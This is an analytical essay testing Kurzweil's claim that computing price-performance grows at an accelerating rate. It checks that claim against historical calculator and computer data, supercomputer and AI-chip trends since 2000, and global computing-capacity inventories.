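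Clerks, adding machines and computers can be compared reasonably well on arithmetic. Nordhaus used a 1909 report by the manufacturer Burroughs, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the American army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. These cases suggest that calculators before the computer were only modestly faster than people, which is consistent with the low growth rate.

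A more serious worry is that Nordhaus's index switches measures exactly where he found the break. Up to about 1944 it relies on the time taken to add two numbers, and afterwards on broader measures of speed. Two checks suggest that the break is real anyway. Addition time alone improved at nearly the same pace as the index between 1900 and 1978. Nordhaus also had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and found it 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The remaining bias probably makes the index understate progress, since early machines could not do most of what modern computers do at any price.

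Using only record-setting machines creates a different problem. If a historical collection contains only a few machines from the 1890s, the best of them is probably worse than the best that existed. As the collection becomes more complete for later years, its records get closer to the true best, which looks like faster growth. A series of records also can't fall, so it doesn't show periods when newer machines were worse value. Including every machine can mislead too, because the average improves faster when competition drives poor performers off the market, even if progress in the best machines does not speed up. Nordhaus made one choice and Koh and Magee the other, and both studies found acceleration over the century, so neither kind of selection is likely to explain all of it.

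However, the studies share some of their sources. AI Impacts notes that Nordhaus's 2001 version and Koh and Magee's computing data both draw heavily on Moravec's collection, and Gray also names Moravec as a source. For the 2007 paper, Nordhaus added US Army technical manuals, his own research on early devices and John McCallum's list of computer prices. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used McCallum's list in 2008 and found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then picked up again. This supports the dip in Nordhaus's table, but it is based partly on the same data.

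The speed-up after 1985 also depends on how one measures a computer. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and 52 percent on a magazine's benchmark for personal computers. Two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only 37 or 38 percent a year, less than Nordhaus's figure for 1945 to 1955. A fair comparison uses the same method for both periods, however, and economists' early studies of mainframe prices found declines of 15 to 30 percent a year, while their more recent estimates range from 25 to 45 percent. Growth seems to have sped up by this method too, but less sharply.

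### Tuomi's attack and Kurzweil's reply

Ilkka Tuomi thinks writers on computing have chosen their evidence too freely. His *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how the law's meaning changed. In 1965 Moore said that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. By 1975 he was describing the most complex chips, and he expected their component count to double every two years by the end of the decade. Others later applied the law to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost, with a doubling time of 18 months.

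Tuomi also checked the arithmetic in Moore's 1975 talk. Larger chips and finer components accounted for a 640-fold increase since 1959, but Moore worked with a chip of 64,000 components and credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design. The chip he cited stored 16,384 bits. In 1979 Moore plotted Intel's products below a curve marking the limit of complexity, most of them by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Switching between the cheapest, the typical and the most advanced chip can therefore produce quite different growth rates.

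This criticism weakens claims of a steady doubling time more than claims of long-run acceleration, because Nordhaus and Nagy et al. measured performance directly instead of relying on Moore's law. But at least one important growth rate in computing was falling around 1975. Moore revised his forecast that year, expecting the growth rate of chip complexity to halve, and the slowest postwar decade in Nordhaus's data began the same year.

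Kurzweil replied to Tuomi as though he had called progress linear. Rieber quotes Kurzweil's example, which compares a computer he used in 1967, running at a quarter of a MIPS and costing several million dollars, with a recent one that ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. If the old machine cost $3 million, price-performance had improved six-million-fold before inflation, or doubled about every 19 months over about 35 years. But two machines give only an average growth rate, so they can't show whether the rate was rising, constant or falling.

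The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly asked whether Kurzweil picked points to fit his curves. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier imagined that some device from 1901 offered better price-performance than those of 2001. Lanier's doubt matters even if no such device existed, because a careless selection could show the same overall improvement but change how the curve bends. Kurzweil's stronger claim depends on that bend.

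### Does one break explain everything?

A single jump in the growth rate in the 1940s could produce much of the evidence that the rate kept rising. Around that time, engineers replaced hand-operated mechanical calculators with electronic machines that ran stored programs. If price-performance barely grew before then and grew at a constant rate afterwards, a logarithmic plot would show a kink. A curve that bends upward would fit that plot better than a straight line, even if the growth rate had changed only once.

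Kurzweil's fitted curve appears to smooth over such a kink. It implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. The extended Koh and Magee data show a rise of roughly 250-fold over a slightly longer period, and Nordhaus's data show almost none. A smooth curve that has to pass through both the adding machines and the later computers spreads the sudden gains of the 1940s over the preceding decades.

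But explaining Nordhaus's postwar data requires at least two upward jumps with a long slowdown between them, not just a single break. At the rates he found, price-performance in 1985 was about 20 times lower than on a constant-growth line drawn from 1945 to 1995, and it caught up by 1995. With so few jumps, it is hard to tell a continuing pattern from two unrelated events. Kurzweil's account of one technology after another could explain a series of jumps, but the second jump does not fit it well. Nordhaus points out that the gains in the last three decades of his data came from improving the same basic technology, Intel-style microprocessors running stored programs.

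The record before 2000 therefore rules out a constant growth rate over the whole century, but it does not show that the rate rose exponentially. Nagy and colleagues warn that a curve that fits past data well may still forecast poorly. Later machines provide a better test. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* notes that recent studies measure a doubling time of more than two years, far longer than the double exponential implies.

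## Has the speed-up of individual devices continued since 2000?

Individual devices have kept improving since 2000, but their growth rate has fallen by most measures, including clock speed, transistor density, supercomputer speed, energy efficiency and price-performance. Kurzweil's double exponential, which he fitted without data from these years, predicted that the growth rate would keep rising.

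### The end of Dennard scaling

The long rise in clock speeds depended on smaller transistors needing less power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, follows from how much power a chip uses when its transistors switch:

power ∝ number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

When engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor by 30 percent, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the capacitance of each one (the charge it needs per volt) fell by 30 percent. Engineers could also cut the voltage by 30 percent and raise the clock speed by 40 percent. Each transistor then used about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48), so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, all switching faster, without running hotter.

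The voltage could not keep falling because transistors that work at a lower voltage leak more current when switched off. The Next Platform (2019) dates the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007, when leakage made chips overheat. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else in the example continues, a chip's power use nearly doubles with each generation. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, and ordinary processors still rarely run much above 3.5 gigahertz. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used a 2002 industry roadmap to project rapid growth in clock speed until 2016, but Rieber notes that actual growth fell far short.

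According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022), clock speed used to rise by 40 percent per generation, and better processor designs with more transistors added another 41 percent, together roughly doubling performance. After 2005, chipmakers relied on adding more processors, or cores, to each chip instead.

Transistors also began to shrink more slowly. Moore gave a doubling time of two years in 1975, but Zhang puts the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years by 2022. Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed less, partly because manufacturers make larger chips and combine several in one package. The number rose 30-fold from Intel's Poulson in 2012 to Apple's M3 Max in 2023, a doubling every 2.2 years.

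Zhang proposes replacing Moore's law with a formula in which the logarithm of density grows as t / ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This is slightly slower than exponential growth. The formula's growth rate falls by about 14 percent between 1975 and 2022. That is too small a fall to match Zhang's own figures, in which the doubling time lengthens from two years to three and the growth rate therefore falls by a third.

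### Supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the most powerful supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a benchmark called Linpack. Linpack puts less demand on a computer's memory than many real programs do, but the speeds of prize-winning scientific applications grew at almost the same rate as Linpack speeds, according to Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*.

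The speed of the slowest machine on the list grew by 91 percent a year until 2008, and by 55 percent a year from then until 2015. Strohmaier and colleagues, who compile the list, traced the slowdown mostly to slower growth in the number of processors per machine, which fell from 29 percent a year to 7 percent after 2008. In systems without accelerators (extra chips for highly parallel calculations), performance per processor kept growing by 45 percent a year because additional cores made up for stagnant clock speeds.

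Strohmaier later blamed the end of Dennard scaling, The Next Platform reported. Many of the slower machines belong to companies, which bought less performance once new processors stopped offering the usual gains. Public laboratories saved up for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, so the list's combined performance did not slow until 2013. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on buyers' behavior, since performance per processor showed no break in 2008. Feldman (2017), writing for TOP500, still considered the cause unsettled.

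Growth has slowed further since 2015. The slowest machine ran at 165 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in 2015 and at 2,857 in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Its speed therefore grew about 28 percent a year, doubling every 2.8 years. The fastest machine improved by about 83 percent a year between 1993 and 2015, but by 46 percent a year between 2015 and 2026.

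The newest Top500 lists exaggerate the slowdown in technology. Only 27 new machines entered in November 2026, the fewest ever, and combined performance rose 4.4 percent in six months. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up chips and memory, not to slower technical progress. Most AI data centers never appear on the list. But the AI boom cannot explain the breaks in 2008 and 2013, which came well before it.

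### Energy efficiency

Koomey's law describes growth in the number of computations per unit of energy. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues originally found that this efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. Zhang reports that Koomey later revised the doubling time to 2.6 years.

Supercomputers have improved at the slower pace. The most efficient one performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.4 billion in 2023, according to Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*. That is also a doubling every 2.6 years. They saw some recovery in the last few years of that period as more machines used accelerators.

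The energy efficiency of the largest machines has improved little since then. Frontier, the fastest in 2023, performed 52.6 billion operations per second per watt. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in 2026, performs 52.1 billion, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). LineShine is at a disadvantage because it has no accelerators, but El Capitan, an American machine that has them, reaches only 60.9 billion. LineShine already draws 42 megawatts, so making such machines much faster without improving their efficiency would take much more power.

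### Price-performance

Kurzweil's curve plots price-performance, so trends in price-performance provide the most direct test. It was growing quickly at the start of the period. AI Impacts reports that in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, computing speed per dollar had most recently been rising tenfold every 3.5 years, or doubling about every year.

A former chip designer, commenting on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, used a Wikipedia list of low-cost systems to check whether the speed-up had continued. A 100-fold improvement took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012. On these figures, the growth rate fell by almost half. The list is informal, and a different choice of systems would change the dates somewhat.

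Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, has better data on AI chips. It divides the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This ratio barely rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

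The longer trend suggests that this burst was not a new acceleration. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which is again about 49 percent a year.

| Period | What the figure covers | Doubling time | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
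|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | Low-cost systems | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 2003–2012 | Low-cost systems | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2012–2023 | Low-cost systems | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 2016–2025 | Nvidia's P100 to GB300 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips sold | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

AI chips have improved quickly, but no faster than computers did in the 1960s. Their doubling time of 1.7 years is close to what Nordhaus found for 1955 to 1975 and much longer than what he found after 1985.

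### Testing Kurzweil's curve

The formula in The Singularity Is Near gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the exponent is 6.00 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or about 16.0. The book accordingly predicted that around that year $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

Kurzweil's own later data fall far short of this. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists the machines with the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023, ending with Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) found this last entry two orders of magnitude below the forecast. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil gave the chip's price-performance as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for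 $1,000, which is about 80 times less than the curve gives. If the curve uses dollars from around 2000, inflation accounts for less than a factor of two.

In a 2024 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil said a newer Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second, apparently per dollar. That would still be less than one-fortieth of the curve's value for that year.

The next table compares several chips with the curve. The 2025 figures convert Epoch AI's measure to 8-bit operations, which use numbers eight binary digits long.

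| Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 2023, 32-bit | 8 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 140-fold |
| Google TPU v5e, 2023, Kurzweil's figure | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 80-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023 price, 8-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 26-fold |
| Average AI chip sold, late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 | 290-fold |
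| Google TPU v6e, late 2025, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 | 110-fold |

The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, comes closest. Its figure, from another comment on the price-performance post, is a theoretical peak speed, as are most of the others. Real programs run slower, often because memory cannot supply data fast enough.

If computers were on Kurzweil's curve in 2000, their price-performance grew more slowly from then to 2023 than it would have at a constant rate. The curve had price-performance doubling every 1.2 years in 2000. At that rate, $1,000 would have bought about 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second by 2023, ten times Kurzweil's own figure for what $1,000 actually bought that year. The shortfall is therefore too large to be explained by a growth rate that rose, but less than he expected.

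The price-performance post nevertheless describes the trend as "essentially unabated" through 2023. Its newest data point, the RX 7600, is 140-fold below the formula. Both can seem right because the chart covers about 21 orders of magnitude, so a 100-fold gap takes up only about a tenth of its height. The post's new curve was also fitted by eye, which makes a gap of this size easy to miss.

In his main text, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, whereas his formula reaches that level by 2026. At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, the TPU v6e's successors would reach it in about 2038.

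### Can low precision and specialized chips rescue the curve?

A defender of the curve might argue that computing now progresses by using shorter numbers. Scientific programs mostly use 64-bit numbers, but AI models can work with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits. If the hardware needed is proportional to the length of the numbers, halving their length doubles the number of operations a chip can perform. The saving can be larger for multiplication. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a talk from January 2026, Stanford's John Hennessy cites 3.7 picojoules of energy for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one.

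Specialized chips also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. An ordinary processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules to control each instruction, many times the energy of the multiplication itself. AI chips arrange multipliers in a grid and pass numbers directly from one to the next, so a single instruction can start many multiplications. Control circuits take up 30 percent of the Intel processor in Hennessy's comparison but only 2 percent of Google's TPU v2, and the share of silicon that does arithmetic is 21 percent on the Intel processor and 39 percent on the TPU.

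Lux, an American supercomputer that joined the TOP500 in November 2026, shows how much the two changes can add. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), it runs at 0.317 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit numbers and 40 with 4-bit numbers. Going from 64 to 8 bits makes it 63 times faster. Shorter numbers account for a factor of eight if the hardware needed for a calculation is proportional to the length of the numbers. The remaining factor of about eight comes mostly from circuits designed for low-precision AI calculations. This split is rough because multipliers shrink more than proportionally as numbers get shorter.

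The gain is smaller when the final answer has to be accurate. A variant of the Linpack test lets computers do most of the work in low precision and then refine the result. By IT Brief UK's figures, Frontier runs this variant about 8 times as fast as the standard test, and Aurora, another American machine, runs it about 11 times as fast. LineShine runs it only 3.6 times as fast.

A 63-fold gain would nearly close the 80-fold gap in 2023, but Kurzweil's figure for that year probably includes that gain. The TPU v5e performs 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so his figure of 130 billion per dollar implies a price of about $3,000. The price-performance post estimated $4,730. If he had counted the chip's slower 16-bit operations instead, the same figure would imply a much lower price.

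Low precision can also raise the growth rate only while numbers keep getting shorter. Epoch AI's measure removes this effect by multiplying the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers they use. By this measure, Nvidia's chips improved 37-fold per dollar between 2016 and 2025. If each 4-bit operation in 2025 counts as equal to a 16-bit operation in 2016, the gain becomes about 150-fold and the doubling time falls from 21 months to 15. Kurzweil's curve rises almost 800-fold over the same years.

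Little room remains for further cuts. On the same proportional assumption, going from 4 bits to 1, the minimum, would give at most another fourfold gain, equal to less than two years of growth on the curve. Quality may suffer well before numbers reach 1 bit. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that AI models running on Nvidia chips already lose some quality at 4 bits compared with 8.

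Specialization has a similar limit. When control circuits take up only 2 percent of a chip, removing them would free almost no space. Even a TPU v2 made entirely of arithmetic circuits would have only 2.6 times as many as the real one, and it could not work without memory, which takes up 44 percent of the chip. Memory bandwidth has also lagged, rising only 12-fold from the TPU v2 to the v7 while peak speed rose 50-fold. Hennessy considers the first decade of specialized chips nearly over, with "Easy gains largely harvested".

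Some commenters on the price-performance post suspected that Nvidia's large profit margins hide further progress. Lower margins would help buyers, but that gain would also be a one-time one. Epoch AI's figures for Google's chips already exclude Nvidia's margin, since they use roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the TPU v6e still falls short by a factor of 110.

The post's main defense is that a new technology will take over from graphics chips and return computing to the curve. Data on past chips can't rule this out. But the gap is widening, and the curve reaches 2.8 × 10^18 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2030. To get there from the TPU v6e's level in 2025, price-performance would have to improve about 6,000-fold in five years, doubling about every five months.

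## Has the world's total computing capacity grown at a rising rate?

Growth in the world's total computing capacity can speed up even while improvement in individual devices slows down, because the total also depends on how many devices people own and which kinds they buy. The most detailed inventory covers 1986 to 2007 and shows a rising growth rate, but the rise depends on graphics chips. The capacity of ordinary computers grew fastest in the late 1990s and more slowly after that. A longer series that runs to 2022 shows a much sharper slowdown after 2013.

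### Counting the world's computers

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, used more than 1,100 sources to track 60 technologies. Most of these technologies store or transmit information, and their capacity grew more slowly than computing capacity. For computing, Hilbert and López counted nine families of machines.

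Six of the nine are general-purpose computers, meaning a person decides what to run on them. They are personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. The other three are application-specific chips that do a fixed job inside other equipment. Microcontrollers control microwave ovens and parts of cars, digital signal processors convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as CD players, and graphics chips draw the image on a screen.

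For each type of machine, Hilbert and López multiplied the number in use by the average performance in instructions per second. Older machines that people still keep count at their own lower speeds. This gives installed capacity, which was far larger than actual use. Counting only the hours when people used general-purpose computers reduces the capacity of those computers to 6 to 9 percent of the installed figure.

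The inventory has totals for only 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Hilbert and López explain in the second part of their article that measuring storage and communication required data on file compression, which were too scarce for more frequent estimates. They considered three equal intervals the minimum for seeing the basic shape of growth.

Hilbert and López's original paper, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), also warns that its computing figures are less solid than the rest. Computer scientists have no generally accepted measure of a computer's performance, so Hilbert and López used MIPS because the available statistics used it. Their totals leave out improvements in software. Their list of application-specific machines is also far from complete, because the category is so broad that in principle it includes even a roulette wheel, as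 a random number generator. They included enough of these machines to show that application-specific machines had more combined capacity than general-purpose computers.

### A rising rate over three intervals

According to the 2012 figures, all the computers in the inventory could together perform 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. General-purpose computers accounted for 3.0 × 10^14, 4.4 × 10^15, 2.9 × 10^17 and 6.4 × 10^18 of these totals in the same years. The table shows the yearly growth of both series.

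| Period | All computers | Doubling time | General-purpose only | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 63% | 17 months | 47% | 22 months |
| 1993–2000 | 87% | 13 months | 82% | 14 months |
| 2000–2007 | 95% | 12 months | 56% | 19 months |

The growth rate of the total rose both times, but much less the second time. The continuously compounded rate rose 28 percent, from 0.49 to 0.63 per year, and then 7 percent, to 0.67. Under double exponential growth, the average rate over equal intervals rises by the same factor each time. A second rise of 28 percent would have meant growth of 123 percent a year after 2000 and a 271-fold increase in capacity by 2007, but Hilbert and López found a 109-fold increase.

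This is only weak evidence against a double exponential, because a small error could have produced the mismatch. If the true total for 2000 was 23 percent lower than the estimate, the growth rate rose by the same factor, 1.2, both times, as a double exponential requires. Estimates of the world's computing capacity differ by much more than that. Three growth rates are enough to show that growth was faster at the end than at the beginning, but too few to identify the curve.

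*Halfway to the Singularity* nevertheless extrapolates from the inventory, which it cites as showing that humanity's machine capacity grew 42-fold, 81-fold and then 130-fold over the three intervals. It finds that if that acceleration continued, the capacity produced each year would reach about 10^35 operations per second by the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil predicted, though it doubts that a trend from 1986 to 2007 can be extended that far. The three figures match the growth of the application-specific chips alone, while the total grew 31-fold, 80-fold and 109-fold. If the total kept growing at 95 percent a year after 2007, it would reach about 2 × 10^31 by 2045, several thousand times less than the extrapolation.

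### Ordinary computers sped up and then slowed

The growth rate of general-purpose computers' capacity rose and then fell, though it ended higher than it began. Capacity grew by 47 percent a year in the first interval, 82 percent a year between 1993 and 2000, and 56 percent a year after that.

In the original paper's yearly figures, the growth rate was stable at about 40 percent until the early 1990s, peaked at 88 percent in 1998, and had fallen to roughly 60 percent by the end of the series. Each figure is that year's capacity divided by the sum of all earlier years' capacities since 1977. This ratio equals the yearly growth rate when growth is steady but lags when growth changes, so the true peak may have come a little before 1998. Either way, the slowdown began well before chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds.

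A chart in the Los Angeles Times' *Calculating the Revolution*, based on the Computer Industry Almanac, provides some independent support for the first interval. It shows the total power of the world's computers rising eleven-fold in six years, apparently up to about 1993. That is 49 percent a year, close to the 47 percent in the inventory.

Growth also slowed when measured by the capacity in use rather than the capacity installed. The share in use varied between 5.8 and 9.1 percent. Continued acceleration would be most likely if that share had fallen from 9.1 to 5.8 percent between 1993 and 2000 and returned to 9.1 percent by 2007. Even then, use would have grown by 71 percent a year from 1993 to 2000 and 66 percent a year from 2000 to 2007.

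### More devices or better ones?

Total capacity is the number of devices times their average performance, so it can grow through more devices or better ones. *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more...?* (Hilbert, 2014) separates these two sources of growth for each interval. The two growth factors multiply, so, for example, 8 percent more general-purpose devices and 36 percent better performance give 47 percent growth in capacity (1.08 × 1.36 = 1.47).

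| Yearly growth | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: number of devices | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| General-purpose: average performance | 36% | 70% | 42% |
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| Application-specific: average performance | 47% | 63% | 81% |
| Application-specific: capacity | 70% | 87% | 101% |

On a logarithmic scale, additional devices account for only about a sixth of the growth in general-purpose capacity over the whole period, and about a fifth of the growth in application-specific capacity. (One sentence in the paper gives 61 and 86 percent as the yearly growth in the numbers of these computers, but its table shows that those are the figures for capacity.)

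Nearly all of the change in growth rates came from the average performance of devices, not their number. The number of general-purpose devices grew at a fairly steady rate. The number of application-specific devices grew more slowly in each interval, while their capacity grew faster.

In this calculation, however, "better" means higher average performance, which rises both when engineers improve a device and when people replace a weak type of device with a powerful one. In 1986, pocket calculators provided 41 percent of all general-purpose capacity. As personal computers replaced them, the average general-purpose machine became much faster, and part of that gain would have occurred even if neither type of device had improved.

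The same happened on a larger scale among application-specific chips. Microcontrollers provided 90 percent of that group's capacity in 1986, and graphics chips provided 97 percent in 2007. Hilbert attributes the group's accelerating performance mainly to graphics chips.

By 2007, graphics chips made up about 94 percent of the world's computing capacity in the inventory, while the share of general-purpose computers had fallen from 41 percent to 3 percent. Leaving out graphics chips in both years reduces average growth between 1986 and 2007 from 81 percent a year to about 59 percent. The world's total therefore depends heavily on how one converts the work of a graphics chip, which performs many simple operations in parallel, into the instructions per second of an ordinary processor. Hilbert and López acknowledge that such conversions are often not straightforward.

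### A sum of exponentials speeds up by itself

The shift to graphics chips also matters because, when several quantities grow exponentially at different constant rates, the growth rate of their sum rises.

Suppose the world has 100 units of one kind of computing, growing by 50 percent a year, and 1 unit of another kind, growing by 150 percent a year. In the first year the total grows by 51 percent, from 101 units to 152.5, because the second kind is still a small part of it. But after ten years the first kind has grown to about 5,770 units and the second to about 9,540, and the total is growing by 112 percent a year.

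| Year | Share of the faster-growing kind | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 11% | 61% |
| 10 | 62% | 112% |
| 15 | 96% | 146% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 149.6% |

The total's growth rate is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by the size of each kind. Since the faster-growing kind keeps gaining share, the average keeps moving toward its rate. The general formula, with sᵢ for the share of each kind, gᵢ for its constant growth rate and g for the growth rate of the total, is:

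g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

dg/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

The second line is the variance of the growth rates across the kinds. A variance is never negative, so if each kind grows at a constant rate, the total's growth rate can't fall. It rises fastest when the two kinds are about equal in size.

This effect closely resembles second-order growth in its early years. While the faster-growing kind is still small, its share of the total multiplies by nearly 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67 each year. The gap between the total's growth rate and 50 percent therefore grows exponentially, by nearly 67 percent a year. On a logarithmic plot, the total bends upward as a double exponential does.

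The growth rate of the sum follows an S-curve, so the difference from a double exponential appears later, when the rate levels off at 150 percent instead of continuing to rise. Someone who saw growth go from 51 to 112 percent in ten years and assumed a double exponential would forecast growth of about 296 percent a year by year 20, twice the true figure. Avoiding this mistake requires looking at the growth of each kind separately.

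The additional computing is real in both cases. But a changing mix can raise the growth rate without Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which better computers speed up the design of the next ones. This kind of rise also stops once the fastest-growing kind of computing dominates, unless new kinds keep appearing, each growing faster than the last.

A rough calculation shows that a changing mix of machines could account for nearly all the acceleration that Hilbert and López found. The calculation assumes that the capacity of graphics chips and the capacity of all their other machines each grew at a constant rate between 1986 and 2007. Microcontrollers had 90 percent of application-specific capacity in 1986, so graphics chips had at most the remaining 10 percent. If they had the full 10 percent, their capacity grew by 107 percent a year, and the capacity of everything else grew by 59 percent a year.

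| Period | Yearly growth in the inventory | Yearly growth if both groups grew at constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 63% | 66% |
| 1993–2000 | 87% | 81% |
| 2000–2007 | 95% | 99% |

In this calculation, graphics chips overtake everything else in about 1996 or 1997, which agrees with Hilbert and López's statement that these chips became dominant around the mid-1990s. A smaller starting share for graphics chips would make the calculated acceleration stronger.

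The calculation shows that the inventory's overall growth rate could have risen without any acceleration in either graphics chips or the rest, so the total alone gives little support to second-order growth. It does not show that both groups grew at constant rates, and general-purpose computers clearly did not. The result also depends on how the machines are grouped. Constant rates for general-purpose and application-specific computers give total growth of 78, 82 and 84 percent, which is much less acceleration, because that division puts the fast-growing graphics chips together with the slower microcontrollers.

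### A longer series

In *Long-run electricity consumption in computing*, Pinto, Brockway and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information the world's computers processed each year from 1975 to 2022. They covered desktops, laptops, servers, smartphones and supercomputers. For each type, they multiplied the number in use by average performance and hours of use. They then converted instructions into bits based on the length of the binary numbers each machine handled, so an instruction counts as more information on a computer that works with longer numbers.

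The amount processed grew by an average of 74.5 percent a year, or by more than eleven orders of magnitude in total. The number of devices rose from roughly 30,000 to almost 8 billion, or about 30 percent a year. The increase in devices therefore accounts for nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, a much larger share than in Hilbert's figures. The share is probably larger mainly because these figures start in 1975, when few people or companies owned a computer. Hilbert's count also includes pocket calculators, which were already common by 1986.

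Pinto and colleagues report growth by period mainly for energy efficiency, measured as information processed per unit of electricity. Efficiency grew by 30 percent a year between 1975 and 1983, by 53 percent between 1983 and 2005, and by 24 percent between 2013 and 2022. Their average for all 47 years implies about 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2013. They attribute the fast growth between 1983 and 2005 to shrinking transistors in desktops and laptops. The efficiency of these machines grew more slowly once clock speeds stagnated between 2003 and 2005. After 2013 it stopped improving, and smartphones accounted for much of the remaining progress.

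Efficiency is only part of the growth in computing, because people can also use more electricity. Multiplying the two gives the information processed:

information processed = electricity used × information per unit of electricity

The electricity used by these devices grew by an average of 24 percent a year over the whole period, but it peaked at 486 terawatt-hours in 2013 and fell to 415 by 2021. Because efficiency grew by 24 percent a year, the amount of information processed still grew after 2013, but only by about 22 percent a year. To match the long-run average, it must have grown by about 90 percent a year between 1975 and 2013.

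| Period | Yearly growth in information processed |
|---|---|
| 1975–2013 | about 90% |
| 2013–2018 | about 17% |
| 2018–2022 | 28% |

Pinto and colleagues state the last figure directly. The first two are approximate and follow from their other results. Growth seems to have sped up after 2018 but remained far below its earlier rate.

### Why the two studies disagree about the totals

Pinto and colleagues' estimate for 1986 is of the same order of magnitude as Hilbert and López's figure for the computing that people actually used. For 1993, 2000 and 2007, it is about ten times higher. The main reasons are:

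- **Hours of use for servers.** Pinto and colleagues assume that servers run all day, every day, while Hilbert and López assume eight hours a day.
- **Office computers.** Hilbert and López treat every personal computer as a home computer. Pinto and colleagues count office computers separately and assume that they run for eight hours on each working day.
- **Performance.** Hilbert and López used a single factor to convert other speed ratings into MIPS, and they extrapolated performance for 2007 because their data ended in 2006. Pinto and colleagues used several benchmarks. For personal computers and servers in 2007, their performance figures are about five times higher and their hours of use about twice as high.

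A constant tenfold difference would not affect growth rates, but this gap opened between 1986 and 1993, so the longer series must have grown faster over those years. If the two estimates were equal in 1986 and differed tenfold in 1993, the yearly growth factor would be 39 percent higher. General-purpose computing would then have grown about 100 percent a year in the first interval instead of 47 percent, and its growth rate would have fallen in each later interval. This is an extreme case, because estimates of the same order of magnitude can still differ several times over. But it shows that the rise in the growth rate of general-purpose computing during the 1990s depends on assumptions about how long people ran their machines.

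The slowdown after 2013 means that the capacity of at least some kinds of computer must have started growing more slowly. If each kind had kept growing at a constant rate, the changing mix could have raised the growth rate of the total but not lowered it.

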